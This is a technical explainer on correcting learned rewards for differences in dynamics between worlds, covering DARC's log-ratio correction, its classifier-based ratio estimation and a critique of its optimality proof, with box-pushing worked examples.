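# Correcting learned rewards for a change of dynamics with transition-likelihood ratios

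## What goes wrong when a learner's actions do not work as the demonstrator's did?

In imitation learning, a program learns a skill from recordings of someone who already has it, instead of from a score that an engineer wrote by hand. This suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify, such as considerate driving. Most imitation learning methods assume that an action does the same thing for the learner as it did for the demonstrator. This is often false, because the learner may have weaker motors or heavier limbs, or may train in a simulator whose friction is slightly off. One family of methods trains classifiers to estimate the ratio between an observed event's likelihood in one environment and its likelihood in the other. These methods then use the logarithm of this ratio to correct the learner's reward, or use the ratio itself to reweight the data.

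### Worlds, rewards and policies

In a simple example, a demonstrator pushes a box towards a mark on the floor. The push succeeds with probability 0.9, and the box slips with probability 0.1. The learner has the same box and mark but a more slippery floor, where success and slipping each have probability 0.5. On both floors, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for slipping.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains the standard terms at length, and nearly all of them apply to the box example. A *state*, s, is a snapshot of whatever the learner needs to know to choose an action (here, where the box is). An *action*, a, is what the learner does (here, push). The *dynamics* are the probabilities p(s' | s, a) of each next state s' given the current state and action, so the two floors differ only in their dynamics. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability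 of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The *reward* is a number that scores a single step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever gives a return of 10. *Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for a policy with a high average return.

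The payment for each outcome is the same on both floors, but the average payment for a push drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Papers in this field mostly write the reward as r(s, a), a function of state and action alone, and assume that both worlds share it. Strictly, the reward in the box example should be r(s, a, s'), because the payment depends on where the box ends up.

The usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler):

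KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average log-ratio between P and Q, weighted by P, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the learner's floor from the demonstrator's is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), about 0.51. The divergence of the demonstrator's floor from the learner's is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. The first figure is larger because the learner's floor produces slips half the time, and slips are rare on the demonstrator's floor.

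### Learning from a demonstrator

The most direct form of imitation is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Its errors are known to compound, because a small mistake carries the learner into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a bigger one.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. To resolve this ambiguity, they looked for a probability distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrator's average on certain measured features,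 such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible, which means it has the highest entropy.

In the resulting model, paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. A path with a total reward of 3 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as one with a total reward of 1. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance, on average, with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road.

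Where actions have random effects, the dynamics enter as well:

p(trajectory) ∝ p(first state) × [product of p(s' | s, a) over the steps] × exp(total reward)

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that the exponential weighting in this formula favours good luck as well as good choices. On the demonstrator's floor, a success gets weight 0.9 × e and a slip gets 0.1, so the chance of success after normalising is about 0.96, higher than the true 0.9. A policy derived from that distribution takes risks as though it had some control over luck. Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the policy vary. The result is *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which maximises the return plus the randomness of the policy's choices.

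*Adversarial imitation* turns the comparison between learner and demonstrator into a training signal. In its best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the learner runs its current policy and records the states and actions. A classifier, the *discriminator*, then trains on a mixture of these records and the demonstrations. It outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. (The original GAIL paper reversed the labels, but most later code uses the convention given here.) The learner's reward is −log(1 − D), so a pair that scores 0.3 gets a reward of about 0.36, and one that scores 0.9 gets about 2.3. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy against that reward, the discriminator retrains on the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats until, ideally, the discriminator does no better than chance. A related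 method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the discriminator a mathematical form that allows a reward function to be extracted after training.

### A disabled joint and a longer wall

Suppose the learner could also drag the box with a rope, and that dragging succeeds seven times in ten on either floor. The demonstrator is right to push, because its pushes succeed nine times in ten, but the learner's succeed only five times in ten, so it ought to drag. The demonstrations contain only pushing, however, so a GAIL discriminator that takes states and actions as input scores pushing higher than dragging. The more closely the learner imitates the demonstrator, the more often it pushes and the less often it succeeds.

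*Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) creates this situation with simulated robots. An intact robot demonstrates running forward, and a robot with some joints disabled has to learn from it. The "half cheetah", a flat two-legged runner, loses the use of a shoulder joint and a hip joint, and the four-legged "ant" loses four joints in its hind legs. The same command to one of these joints no longer has the effect it had on the intact robot. For both robots, the intact robot's policy performed poorly when run unchanged on the damaged body.

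Milder changes in dynamics also hurt imitation. In *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Gangwani and Peng (2020) trained a demonstrator ant to walk under normal gravity. GAIL did well when the learner had the same gravity but failed when the learner's gravity was halved. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019) tested learners whose bodies were heavier, lighter or differently proportioned than the demonstrator's. Of the methods tested, GAIL seemed the most sensitive to these differences, while AIRL remained competitive on two of the simpler tasks. Kang and colleagues instead found that GAIL did better than AIRL when both trained in the learner's environment. The bodies and tasks differed between the studies, and Kang and colleagues used only three random seeds per method, so the ranking is not very reliable.

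AIRL's difficulties are a little surprising, because it is meant to learn a reward that still works when the dynamics change. The timing of the change may explain them. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) notes that AIRL lets the learner train in the demonstrator's environment and introduces the new dynamics only at test time. A learner that can train only in its own environment faces the mismatch from the start.

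An obvious response is to ignore the demonstrator's actions and copy their results. Gangwani and Peng do this, on the grounds that an expert's actions are of little use once they have different results for the learner. This would work for the box. A learner trying to match the demonstrator's 90% success rate would get closer by dragging the box with the rope (70%) than by pushing it (50%), so it would use the rope.

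The second picture from Kang and colleagues shows where this stops working. A point has to travel from the top left corner of a maze to the bottom left, going round the end of a wall. In the learner's world the wall is longer, and it now separates two neighbouring positions that were one step apart for the demonstrator. No action takes the learner from one to the next, so it cannot reproduce the demonstrator's sequence of positions. When Kang and colleagues trained AIRL in the world with the longer wall, using the original demonstrations, the learned reward was highest at a corner close to the goal, and the agent went there and stayed. The same problem can arise without walls. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of methods that imitate states alone, gives the example of a robot whose torque limits or friction differ from those of human muscle. From a state that both can occupy, the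 robot may have no action that produces the human's next state.

The methods that correct the reward keep the demonstrator's actions and put the difference in dynamics into the calculation explicitly.

### Two meanings of "source" and "target"

The terms *source* and *target* are used differently in work on transfer and work on imitation. The correction first became prominent in transfer, where there is no demonstrator. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy with a known reward in a cheap or safe setting and then uses it in another. One of its examples is an archer who practises outdoors in a crosswind, where the best shot aims a little to the left, for an indoor competition, where the best shot goes straight ahead. The practice range is the source and the competition range is the target. In imitation work, the source is the world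 where the demonstrations come from, and the target is the world where the learner trains.

The examples make the confusion worse because they look alike. Eysenbach and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both call an intact robot the source and a damaged one the target. But Eysenbach and colleagues train the policy on the intact robot and later run it on the damaged one, while Kang and colleagues train the policy on the damaged robot, using demonstrations from the intact one.

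A reader who carries a formula from one literature to the other without translating "source" and "target" will get the sign of the correction wrong. The terms *practice world* and *reference world* avoid this error. The practice world is where the policy acts while it trains, and the reference world is the one whose transitions the policy's experience should resemble. The correction uses a ratio that always has the reference world's transition probability in the numerator and the practice world's in the denominator.

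| Work | "Source" | "Target" | Practice world | Reference world | Where the policy ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues (transfer) | simulator or practice facility | world of eventual use | source | target | reference world |
| Kang and colleagues (imitation) | demonstrator's world | learner's world | target | source | practice world, in the experiments |
| Liu and colleagues (imitation) | demonstrator's world | learner's world | target | source | practice world |

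The last row refers to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, whose motivating cases include patients who share a treatment goal but react differently to the same treatment. Both usages remain current. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, keep the transfer sense although imitation is part of their method. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses the imitation sense, with labelled demonstrations from the source and unlabelled trajectories from the target. Kang and colleagues slip into the transfer convention at one point, writing that they collect experience from the target "less frequently", but in their own algorithm the learner acts in the target at every step and visits the source only once every 30 or 100 steps.

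Transfer and imitation also differ in where the policy is finally deployed. In transfer, the policy trains in one world and is then deployed in the reference world. In imitation, it normally stays in the world where it trained, and the demonstrator's world only supplies data. The work of Kang and colleagues is a partial exception. Both worlds in their experiments are simulated, but their intended use is a demonstration given in the real world and a learner that trains in a simulator. A practical application would then deploy the policy in the real world, a step they leave out of their paper.

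In the box example, the demonstrator's floor (0.9 and 0.1) is the reference world. The learner's floor (0.5 and 0.5) is the practice world and also where the learner must push boxes after training.

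## Why does a difference in dynamics become a term in the reward?

In maximum-entropy models of behaviour, the probability of a trajectory is its likelihood under the dynamics multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which the log-probability of each transition is added to the reward for the same step. A change in the dynamics therefore has the same effect as a change in the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues used this fact to build a transfer method called DARC (Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers). At every step, the policy receives the ordinary reward plus a correction for the difference in dynamics.

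### From two distributions to one extra term

DARC starts from two probability distributions over trajectories. The first describes the desired behaviour in the reference world:

p(τ) = (1/Z) × p(s₁) × [product of p_reference(s' | s, a) over the steps] × exp(total reward)

Here τ is a trajectory, s₁ is its first state, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The second distribution describes what the policy π does in the practice world:

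q(τ) = p(s₁) × [product of p_practice(s' | s, a) × π(a | s) over the steps]

The two worlds share their states, actions, rewards and starting conditions, and differ only in their dynamics. Training can change only the policy. DARC looks for the policy that brings q as close as possible to p, and measures closeness by KL(q ‖ p), the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over trajectories drawn from q. The logarithms are:

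log q(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σ [ log p_practice(s' | s, a) + log π(a | s) ]

log p(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σ [ log p_reference(s' | s, a) + r(s, a) ] − log Z

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the starting state and gives the negative of the divergence:

−KL(q ‖ p) = average under q of Σ [ r(s, a) − log π(a | s) + log p_reference(s' | s, a) − log p_practice(s' | s, a) ] − log Z

Since log Z does not depend on the policy, minimising the divergence means maximising the average of the bracketed terms. The first term is the reward. The second, −log π(a | s), averages to the entropy of the policy's choices. The last two form the log-ratio correction. If the worlds have the same dynamics, the correction is zero on every step, and the objective reduces to the maximum-entropy reinforcement learning objective that Levine describes.

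The order of the two distributions determines which behaviour the learner has to sample. KL(q ‖ p), usually called the reverse KL divergence, is an average over what the policy does in the practice world, where experience is easy to collect. KL(p ‖ q) would be an average over near-ideal behaviour in the reference world, and a learner that could sample such behaviour would already have nearly solved the problem.

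Fixing the dynamics of q also removes the bias towards good luck that comes with the exponential weighting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this bias comes from valuing an action by the logarithm of the average *exponential* of what follows. A gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing, would be valued at about 7.7 instead of 1. DARC's objective takes ordinary averages over the practice world's real dynamics, so it does not overvalue actions because of lucky outcomes that the policy cannot influence.

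### What the correction does to a push

With the demonstrator's floor as the reference world, the correction is log(0.9/0.5) for a successful push of the box and log(0.1/0.5) for a slip.

| Outcome of a push | Probability, reference | Probability, practice | Reward | Correction | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.588 | 1.588 |
| Slip | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
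| Average on the learner's floor | | | 0.5 | −0.511 | −0.011 |

The correction adds a bonus for a success, because successes are more likely on the demonstrator's floor than on the learner's, and a penalty for a slip, because slips are more likely on the learner's. The two outcomes are equally likely on the learner's floor, but the penalty is larger than the bonus, so the correction averages −0.511 per push. This average is the negative of the KL divergence of the learner's outcome distribution from the demonstrator's.

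For any state and action, the correction averaged over the practice world's outcomes equals −KL(p_practice ‖ p_reference). This is never positive and is zero only where the two worlds agree, so an action can't earn a bonus on average, even though single transitions can. Eysenbach and colleagues also explain this in terms of data compression, where a code designed to store transitions from the reference world as compactly as possible is used for transitions from the practice world. In the box example, each success takes about 0.85 bits less than it would in a code designed for the learner's floor, and each slip takes about 2.3 bits more. The average push takes 0.74 bits more, and this average can't be negative because no code is shorter on average than the one designed for the data.

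The correction therefore steers a policy away from actions whose effects differ between the two worlds, regardless of which world they work better in. Dragging the box with the rope succeeds 70% of the time on both floors, so its correction is zero and its average reward stays at 0.7. In a one-step choice, a maximum-entropy learner picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its average reward. A learner that knew the true reward would push 45% of the time without the correction and 33% with it, dragging more instead. This helps if the learner stays on the slippery floor. It hurts if the learner is only practising there and will later work on the demonstrator's floor, because pushing succeeds 90% of the time on that floor.

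The size of the effect also depends on the units of the reward. If a successful push earned a reward of 100 instead of 1, the average correction would still be −0.511 and would hardly affect the choice. The usual control for this is the *temperature*, a number α that divides the reward inside the exponential, as Levine explains. In DARC's objective, dividing the reward by α is equivalent to keeping the reward unchanged and multiplying both the entropy and the correction by α, so a higher temperature gives a more random policy and a stronger correction.

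### A limit on exploiting the difference

Because the correction averages out to a negative KL divergence, DARC's objective is the same as maximising reward plus entropy in the practice world, minus the total divergence between the worlds along the policy's path. Eysenbach and colleagues turn this penalty into a constraint. For some positive number ε, the corrected problem has the same solution as this one:

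maximise reward + entropy in the practice world, using only policies for which the average of Σ KL(p_practice ‖ p_reference) over a run is at most ε

They describe the permitted policies as those that do not "exploit" the difference in dynamics. In one of their examples, a driver practises on a dry racetrack for a winter race on an icy road. Aggressive driving works on the dry track but fails on ice, so the constraint rules out manoeuvres that rely on grip, however fast they are on the dry track.

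ε is the amount of divergence that the corrected solution happens to use, not a value chosen in advance. With the rope available, the corrected learner pushes 33% of the time at a divergence of 0.51 per push, so ε is about 0.17. Its policy has the highest reward plus entropy of all policies that use no more divergence than this. ε falls as the weight on the correction rises. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight according to how much the policy is currently exploiting the difference in dynamics, but leave this to future work.

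### The near-optimality theorem

Steering clear of the differences is a sensible strategy only if a good policy can afford to do so. Eysenbach and colleagues state a condition under which the corrected policy is nearly the best available for the reference world:

return of the DARC policy ≥ return of the best policy − 4 × R_max × √(ε/2)

Both returns are measured in the reference world and include the entropy bonus. R_max is the largest such return any trajectory can have, and ε is the limit from the constraint. The stated assumption is that the reference world's best policy earns a similar return in both worlds, with a gap of at most 2 × R_max × √(ε/2). The paper calls this assumption "lightweight", and it does allow the practice world to contain any number of policies that earn high returns there but fail in the reference world.

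The proof first shows that any policy within the limit ε earns similar returns in the two worlds. Its returns differ by at most R_max times the total difference between its trajectory probabilities in the two worlds, and Pinsker's inequality limits that total difference to 2 × √(KL/2). The proof then compares the DARC policy with the reference world's best policy. The DARC policy has the highest practice-world return of all policies within the limit, so it does at least as well there as the best policy, provided that the best policy is also within the limit. Moving to the reference world can lower the DARC policy's return and raise the best policy's return, each by up to 2 × R_max × √(ε/2), which accounts for the factor of 4.

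The argument fails at the proviso. Eysenbach and colleagues use their written assumption to infer that the best policy lies within the limit. But the first part of the proof only shows that a small divergence implies similar returns, and the converse is false.

Suppose the learner can either leave the box where it is, for a reward of 0, or send it down a chute that drops it at one of two marks, each with a reward of 1. In the practice world the box lands on the left mark with probability 0.99 and on the right with probability 0.01. In the reference world these probabilities are reversed. The best policy earns the same return in both worlds, so the written assumption holds. Yet the divergence for each use of the chute is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.99), or about 4.5. An uncorrected maximum-entropy learner uses the chute 73% of the time. The correction lowers the chute's average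 reward from 1 to about −3.5, so a corrected learner uses it only about 3% of the time.

In the reference world, this learner collects an average reward of 0.03 when it could have collected 0.73. The example still satisfies the theorem's inequality, because the allowance for error is large enough to cover the loss. However, it shows that similar returns do not imply a small divergence, so the proof, which relies on that implication, fails.

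The theorem holds if it directly assumes that the divergence between the best policy's trajectories in the two worlds is small. Guo and colleagues restate the assumption this way and call it "stringent". Without it, their own bound on DARC's loss includes this divergence, which may be arbitrarily large.

Even the repaired theorem gives a useful bound only when ε is very small. If returns range from 0 to R_max, no policy can lose more than R_max, and the theorem permits a loss that large once ε reaches 1/8. Because ε adds up the divergence over a whole run, it can pass 1/8 quickly, and a single certain push of the box contributes 0.51. The theorem also applies to performance in the reference world, whereas in imitation the policy normally stays in the practice world.

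*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) removes the assumption altogether. It studies a policy that trains inside a learned model (the practice world) of the real environment (the reference world). The method requires every reward to be positive and adds the log-ratio correction to the *logarithm* of the reward. The average of the new quantity in the model is then a lower bound on the logarithm of the real return, for any policy and any model, however inaccurate. However, the bound may be very loose. A one-step version of it for the chute guarantees a return of at least e^−4.5, or about 0.01, when the true return is 1. Training the model together with the policy can tighten the bound, but this isn't possible when the practice world is a fixed simulator or a second robot.

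Chen, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) prove a more modest bound in *DADiff*, on the gap between one policy's returns in the two worlds. The bound grows with the KL divergence along the policy's path, much as in the first part of the DARC proof. They keep the idea of a reward penalty but criticise classifiers for drawing only coarse distinctions between worlds. They instead estimate the divergence with a diffusion model, which generates a next state by removing noise in many small steps. They train the model on reference-world transitions and penalise practice-world transitions that it denoises poorly. The penalty has an adjustable weight and is never negative, even for a single transition, so a lucky success earns no bonus, unlike in DARC. In tests on four simulated robots with altered joints, limbs, friction or gravity, their method outperformed existing ones.

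### What DARC achieved in experiments

In their first experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues used a small grid where the agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom left. An obstacle blocked the direct route in the reference world but not in the practice world. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the practice world found the direct route. With the correction, the agent training in the practice world learned to go around the place where the obstacle would be, because moves through that spot carried a large penalty.

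Their archery task is harder to interpret. On the outdoor practice range, the wind averages 1 unit from left to right, with a standard deviation of 1, and the best angle is 0.8 degrees to the left. On the indoor competition range, the wind averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the best angle is straight ahead. They trained classifiers on 10,000 shots from each range and plotted the corrected outdoor reward against the angle. The angle that maximised the corrected reward worked well indoors.

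However, the plot shows the logarithm of the average of exp(reward), while DARC maximises the ordinary average of the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues mention that ordinary averages "did not yield meaningful results", and suggest that the ordinary average may be too loose a lower bound on the exponential one. Their wind figures suggest a more specific reason. For a given angle, the ranges differ only in the wind, so the KL divergence is about 9.4 at every angle. The correction therefore subtracts 9.4 on average whichever angle the archer chooses, and the best angle remains 0.8 degrees to the left. The exponential average avoids this problem because multiplying exp(reward) by the likelihood ratio and averaging outdoors gives exactly the indoor average of exp(reward). The plot is good evidence that the classifiers estimated the ratio well, but maximising DARC's own objective would have given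 the wrong angle.

The main experiments used a simulated seven-jointed reaching arm, half cheetah and ant. The practice robot was intact, while the reference robot had one joint that produced no force regardless of the command. For each robot, Eysenbach and colleagues broke the joint whose failure left a policy trained on the intact robot furthest behind one trained on the broken robot. This gave the correction as much to fix as possible. A fourth task rewarded the half cheetah for running in either direction. Running backwards is easier to learn, but the reference world had a wall about three metres behind the starting point.

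They compared DARC with eight baselines:

- reinforcement learning in the practice world alone
- reinforcement learning in the reference world alone
- the same, with ten times as many learning updates per step
- training in the practice world followed by fine-tuning in the reference world
- reweighting the practice-world samples by the likelihood ratio
- two methods that learn a model of the dynamics, MBPO and PETS
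- MATL, an earlier transfer method

On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat the final performance of a policy trained directly in the reference world, using 5 to 10 times less experience from that world. It used this experience only to train its classifiers. Policies trained in the practice world without the correction did much worse on all four tasks.

DARC's advantage over the other baselines was less consistent. Fine-tuning did as well as DARC on the arm and the broken half cheetah, and making more updates in the reference world also worked well on the arm. The two model-learning methods did well on those robots but poorly on the broken ant, whose state has 111 dimensions. This supports the view that telling two worlds apart is easier than predicting either in full. Each result comes from three random seeds.

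In the arm experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues recorded the correction's value during training but left it out of the reward for the first 100,000 steps. The value fell steadily as the policy learned to rely on the joint that would be broken in the reference world. Once they added the correction to the reward, its value rose, reaching zero, the highest average it can have, after about a million steps. By then the policy was making only movements that look the same on both robots. Its reward on the broken robot began to rise only after they added the correction.

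These robot tasks suit the method unusually well. The best policy for a robot with a dead joint can send that joint a command of zero, and an intact robot given the same command moves the same way. The best policy therefore has almost no divergence and meets the stronger condition the proof requires. Guo and colleagues later confirmed that DARC learns commands near zero for the broken joint, and found that it transfers much worse when the practice robot is the damaged one. Eysenbach and colleagues noted that DARC worked best on tasks with many solutions in the practice world, only some of which suit the reference world.

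Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, object that most papers in this area test their methods on their own environments, and they offer a common benchmark. It covers walking robots, mazes and a robotic hand, with changes that include friction and gravity from a tenth to five times their normal values. None of the methods they tested, which included DARC, did best across all the changes.

### Learning to stand with no reward

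In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid a task reward of zero, so apart from entropy, the policy had only the correction to learn from. A fall ended the run in the reference world, but in the practice world every run lasted 300 steps regardless. The rule for ending a run counts as part of the dynamics, so the correction heavily penalizes continuing after a fall, which never happens in the reference world. DARC learned to keep the robot upright for nearly the whole run. Policies trained in either world on the zero reward alone fell immediately.

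Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the correction may produce safe behaviour without a reward designed for it. A robot could practise on soft mats and still learn not to fall, as long as it had some data from a setting where someone stops it when it falls. The effect depends on the robot being stopped in the reference world. If the two worlds were swapped, a fall would end the practice run, and the correction would have nothing after the fall to penalise.

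### Why the correction has to include the action

Before DARC, *Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning* (MATL; Wulfmeier, Posner and Abbeel, 2017) also rewarded policies for making two systems look alike. MATL trains two policies at once, one in a simulator and one on a "robot", which in the experiments was a second simulator with different physics. A discriminator predicts which system a sequence of states came from, and each policy earns an extra reward for sequences that the discriminator attributes to the other system. The simulator policy also gets many additional updates on the task reward alone, since simulated experience is easy to collect. It therefore tends to learn first, and the extra reward then leads the robot policy toward similar sequences of states.

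This helped most when the robot had little other guidance. In one test, a one-legged hopper had to move forward, but the only feedback on the robot side was a penalty for falling. A policy trained only on the robot side barely moved, because standing still is the safest way to avoid a fall. Direct transfer and fine-tuning of the simulator policy did slightly better, and the hopper travelled clearly further with every version of MATL.

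MATL's discriminator isn't given the actions, and Eysenbach and colleagues built a grid to show the consequence. In one square, "up" and "down" have opposite effects in the two worlds. They collected data with a policy that chose moves uniformly at random, so the agent left that square upwards and downwards equally often in both worlds. A classifier given only the states can do no better than chance there, but one that is also given the action can tell the worlds apart after a single vertical move, because "up" leads upwards in only one of them. DARC solved the task in 80% of trials and MATL in none.

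The grid is an extreme case designed to separate the two methods, but DARC also outperformed MATL on all four robot tasks. If a policy always took the same action in a given state, the state would determine the action, and a discriminator like MATL's could still detect the difference in dynamics. Maximum-entropy policies randomise their actions, so leaving the action out of the discriminator's input matters more.

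## How can classifiers estimate a ratio of transition probabilities?

The log-ratio correction depends on the probability of a transition in each world, and both probabilities are usually unknown. A learner could fit a dynamics model to each world's data and divide one predicted probability by the other. DARC instead trains classifiers to predict which world a transition came from, and computes the ratio from their outputs. This is often easier because a classifier only has to learn how the worlds differ. A dynamics model of the slippery floor would also have to capture the weight of the box and the movement of the arm, which are the same on both floors. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) notes that two distributions can each be complex while their ratio is simple, but describes the choice between estimating ratios and estimating densities as an open question.

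### From guesses to ratios

Suppose the transition classifier sees (s, a, s') and outputs q, the probability that this transition came from the reference world. Its *logit* is log(q / (1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds, so q = 0.5 gives a logit of 0 and q = 0.9 gives about 2.2. By Bayes' rule, the logit of a perfect classifier is a sum:

transition logit = log [ p_reference(s' | s, a) / p_practice(s' | s, a) ] + log [ p(s, a | reference) / p(s, a | practice) ] + log [ p(reference) / p(practice) ]

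The part that compares the dynamics is the log-ratio correction. The rest depends on how often the pair (s, a) appears in each world's data and on how large the two data sets are. A state-action classifier, which never sees s', has a logit made up of exactly that remainder. Subtracting it leaves the correction:

log-ratio correction = transition logit − state-action logit

Eysenbach and colleagues interpret this difference as how much seeing the next state s' helps in guessing which world the transition came from. If s' does not change the odds, the correction is zero.

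Both classifiers minimise a cross-entropy loss. For the transition classifier, it is:

loss = − [average of log q(s, a, s') over reference data] − [average of log(1 − q(s, a, s')) over practice data]

The state-action classifier has the same loss with q(s, a) in place of q(s, a, s'). Each classifier's loss is lowest when its output equals the probability that the input came from the reference data. For a transition that appears m times in the reference data and n times in an equally large set of practice data, this probability is m / (m + n).

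The two averages carry equal weight, so a larger data set does not count for more. Training the classifiers on pooled data with unequal data set sizes would shift both logits by the same amount, leaving their difference unchanged. A single classifier can also train on an artificially balanced sample. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that over-sampling or under-sampling a class does not change the recovered ratio, as long as the formula accounts for the class proportions.

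### The box example with counts

Suppose the demonstrator and the learner each record 1,000 attempts to move the box. The demonstrator pushes 800 times and drags with the rope 200 times, and the learner does the reverse. As before, pushes succeed 90% of the time for the demonstrator and 50% for the learner, and drags succeed 70% of the time.

| Event | Demonstrator's data | Learner's data | Odds | Logit |
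|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, success | 720 | 100 | 7.2 | 1.974 |
| Push, slip | 80 | 100 | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| Push, either outcome | 800 | 200 | 4 | 1.386 |
| Drag, success | 140 | 560 | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Drag, slip | 60 | 240 | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Drag, either outcome | 200 | 800 | 0.25 | −1.386 |

For a successful push, the correction is 1.974 − 1.386 = 0.588, and for a slip it is −0.223 − 1.386 = −1.609. Both match the values calculated from the known probabilities, without requiring estimates of 0.9 or 0.5. For a drag, the logits cancel, so the correction is zero.

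Without the state-action classifier, the learner would have to use the transition logit as the correction. Pushes on the learner's own floor would then receive an average bonus of about 0.88, whereas the true correction averages −0.51. Every drag would receive a penalty of 1.386, although drags work equally well on both floors. In the earlier one-step choice, the corrected learner would push 89% of the time instead of 33%.

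This error comes entirely from how often each data set contains each action. The demonstrator pushed more, so pushing looks typical of the reference world, and the learner gets a reward for copying the habit, as it would from a GAIL discriminator. Averaging the ratio over the practice world's outcomes is a simple check for this error, because the correct ratio averages exactly 1 if the practice world can produce every outcome that the reference world can. For a push, the correct ratio averages 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, while the transition classifier alone gives 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.

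Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by removing the state-action classifier from DARC. The policy did considerably worse on the reaching arm, and the results on their other tasks also favoured using both classifiers. The same policy collects both data sets in DARC, but it ends up in different states when a joint is broken, so the frequencies still differ. In imitation, the demonstrator and the learner also choose different actions, which probably makes the state-action classifier more important.

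### Training the classifiers alongside the policy

DARC trains its classifiers and its policy together, in a loop:

1. The current policy acts in the practice world, and DARC stores the transitions.
2. On every tenth iteration, the policy also acts in the reference world, and those transitions go into a separate store.
3. Both classifiers take a training step on a batch from the two stores.
4. DARC adds the difference between their logits to the reward of the practice-world transitions.
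5. A maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on those transitions.

DARC leaves the correction out of the reward for at least the first 100,000 steps, which Eysenbach and colleagues found made training slightly more stable.

The two classifiers share a network, which outputs the state-action logit h(s, a). A second network outputs g(s, a, s'), and the transition logit is g + h. Subtracting the state-action logit from the transition logit leaves g as the correction, so the subtraction cannot introduce an error from h. The transition loss trains both networks.

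Reference-world data are scarce, so DARC also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the classifiers' inputs. On the reaching arm, the method performed poorly with little or no noise and with too much. Eysenbach and colleagues think the classifiers probably overfit when there was too little noise and underfit when there was too much. They used the same noise level in all their experiments without tuning it.

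Later work also limits the size of the correction. DARA, a version of DARC for fixed data sets, clips it to between −10 and 10 and by default multiplies it by 0.1, so one bad estimate can change the reward of a step by at most 1 (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026, *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*). However, clipping also gives all ratios above e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the same correction.

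### Why a good classifier can give a bad ratio

When two distributions barely overlap, a classifier can tell their samples apart almost perfectly and still give a poor estimate of their ratio. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the *density-chasm problem*.

Suppose a next state is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely in the reference world as in the practice world. With equally large data sets, the classifier's correct output for that state is about 0.99995. If the ratio were e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million), the correct output would be about 0.9999997. Both outputs label nearly every sample of the state correctly, and their total losses over 10,000 reference-world samples of it differ by less than half a unit. Only practice-world samples of the state could show which ratio is right, and there would be one for every 22,000 reference-world samples in the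 first case and one for every 3.3 million in the second. But the corrections differ by 5, which is a lot when the task reward for a push is 1.

Rhodes and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other. Their classifier had the correct mathematical form and only one adjustable number, so they could search a grid for the value that best fit the samples. Even with 10,000 samples, that value was far from the true one. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

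In their experience, the trouble starts when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats (the unit for divergences computed with natural logarithms). This threshold can't be sharp, because the divergence between their two bell curves is only about 13 nats by the standard formula. The divergence for a push of the box is 0.37 nats, far below both figures.

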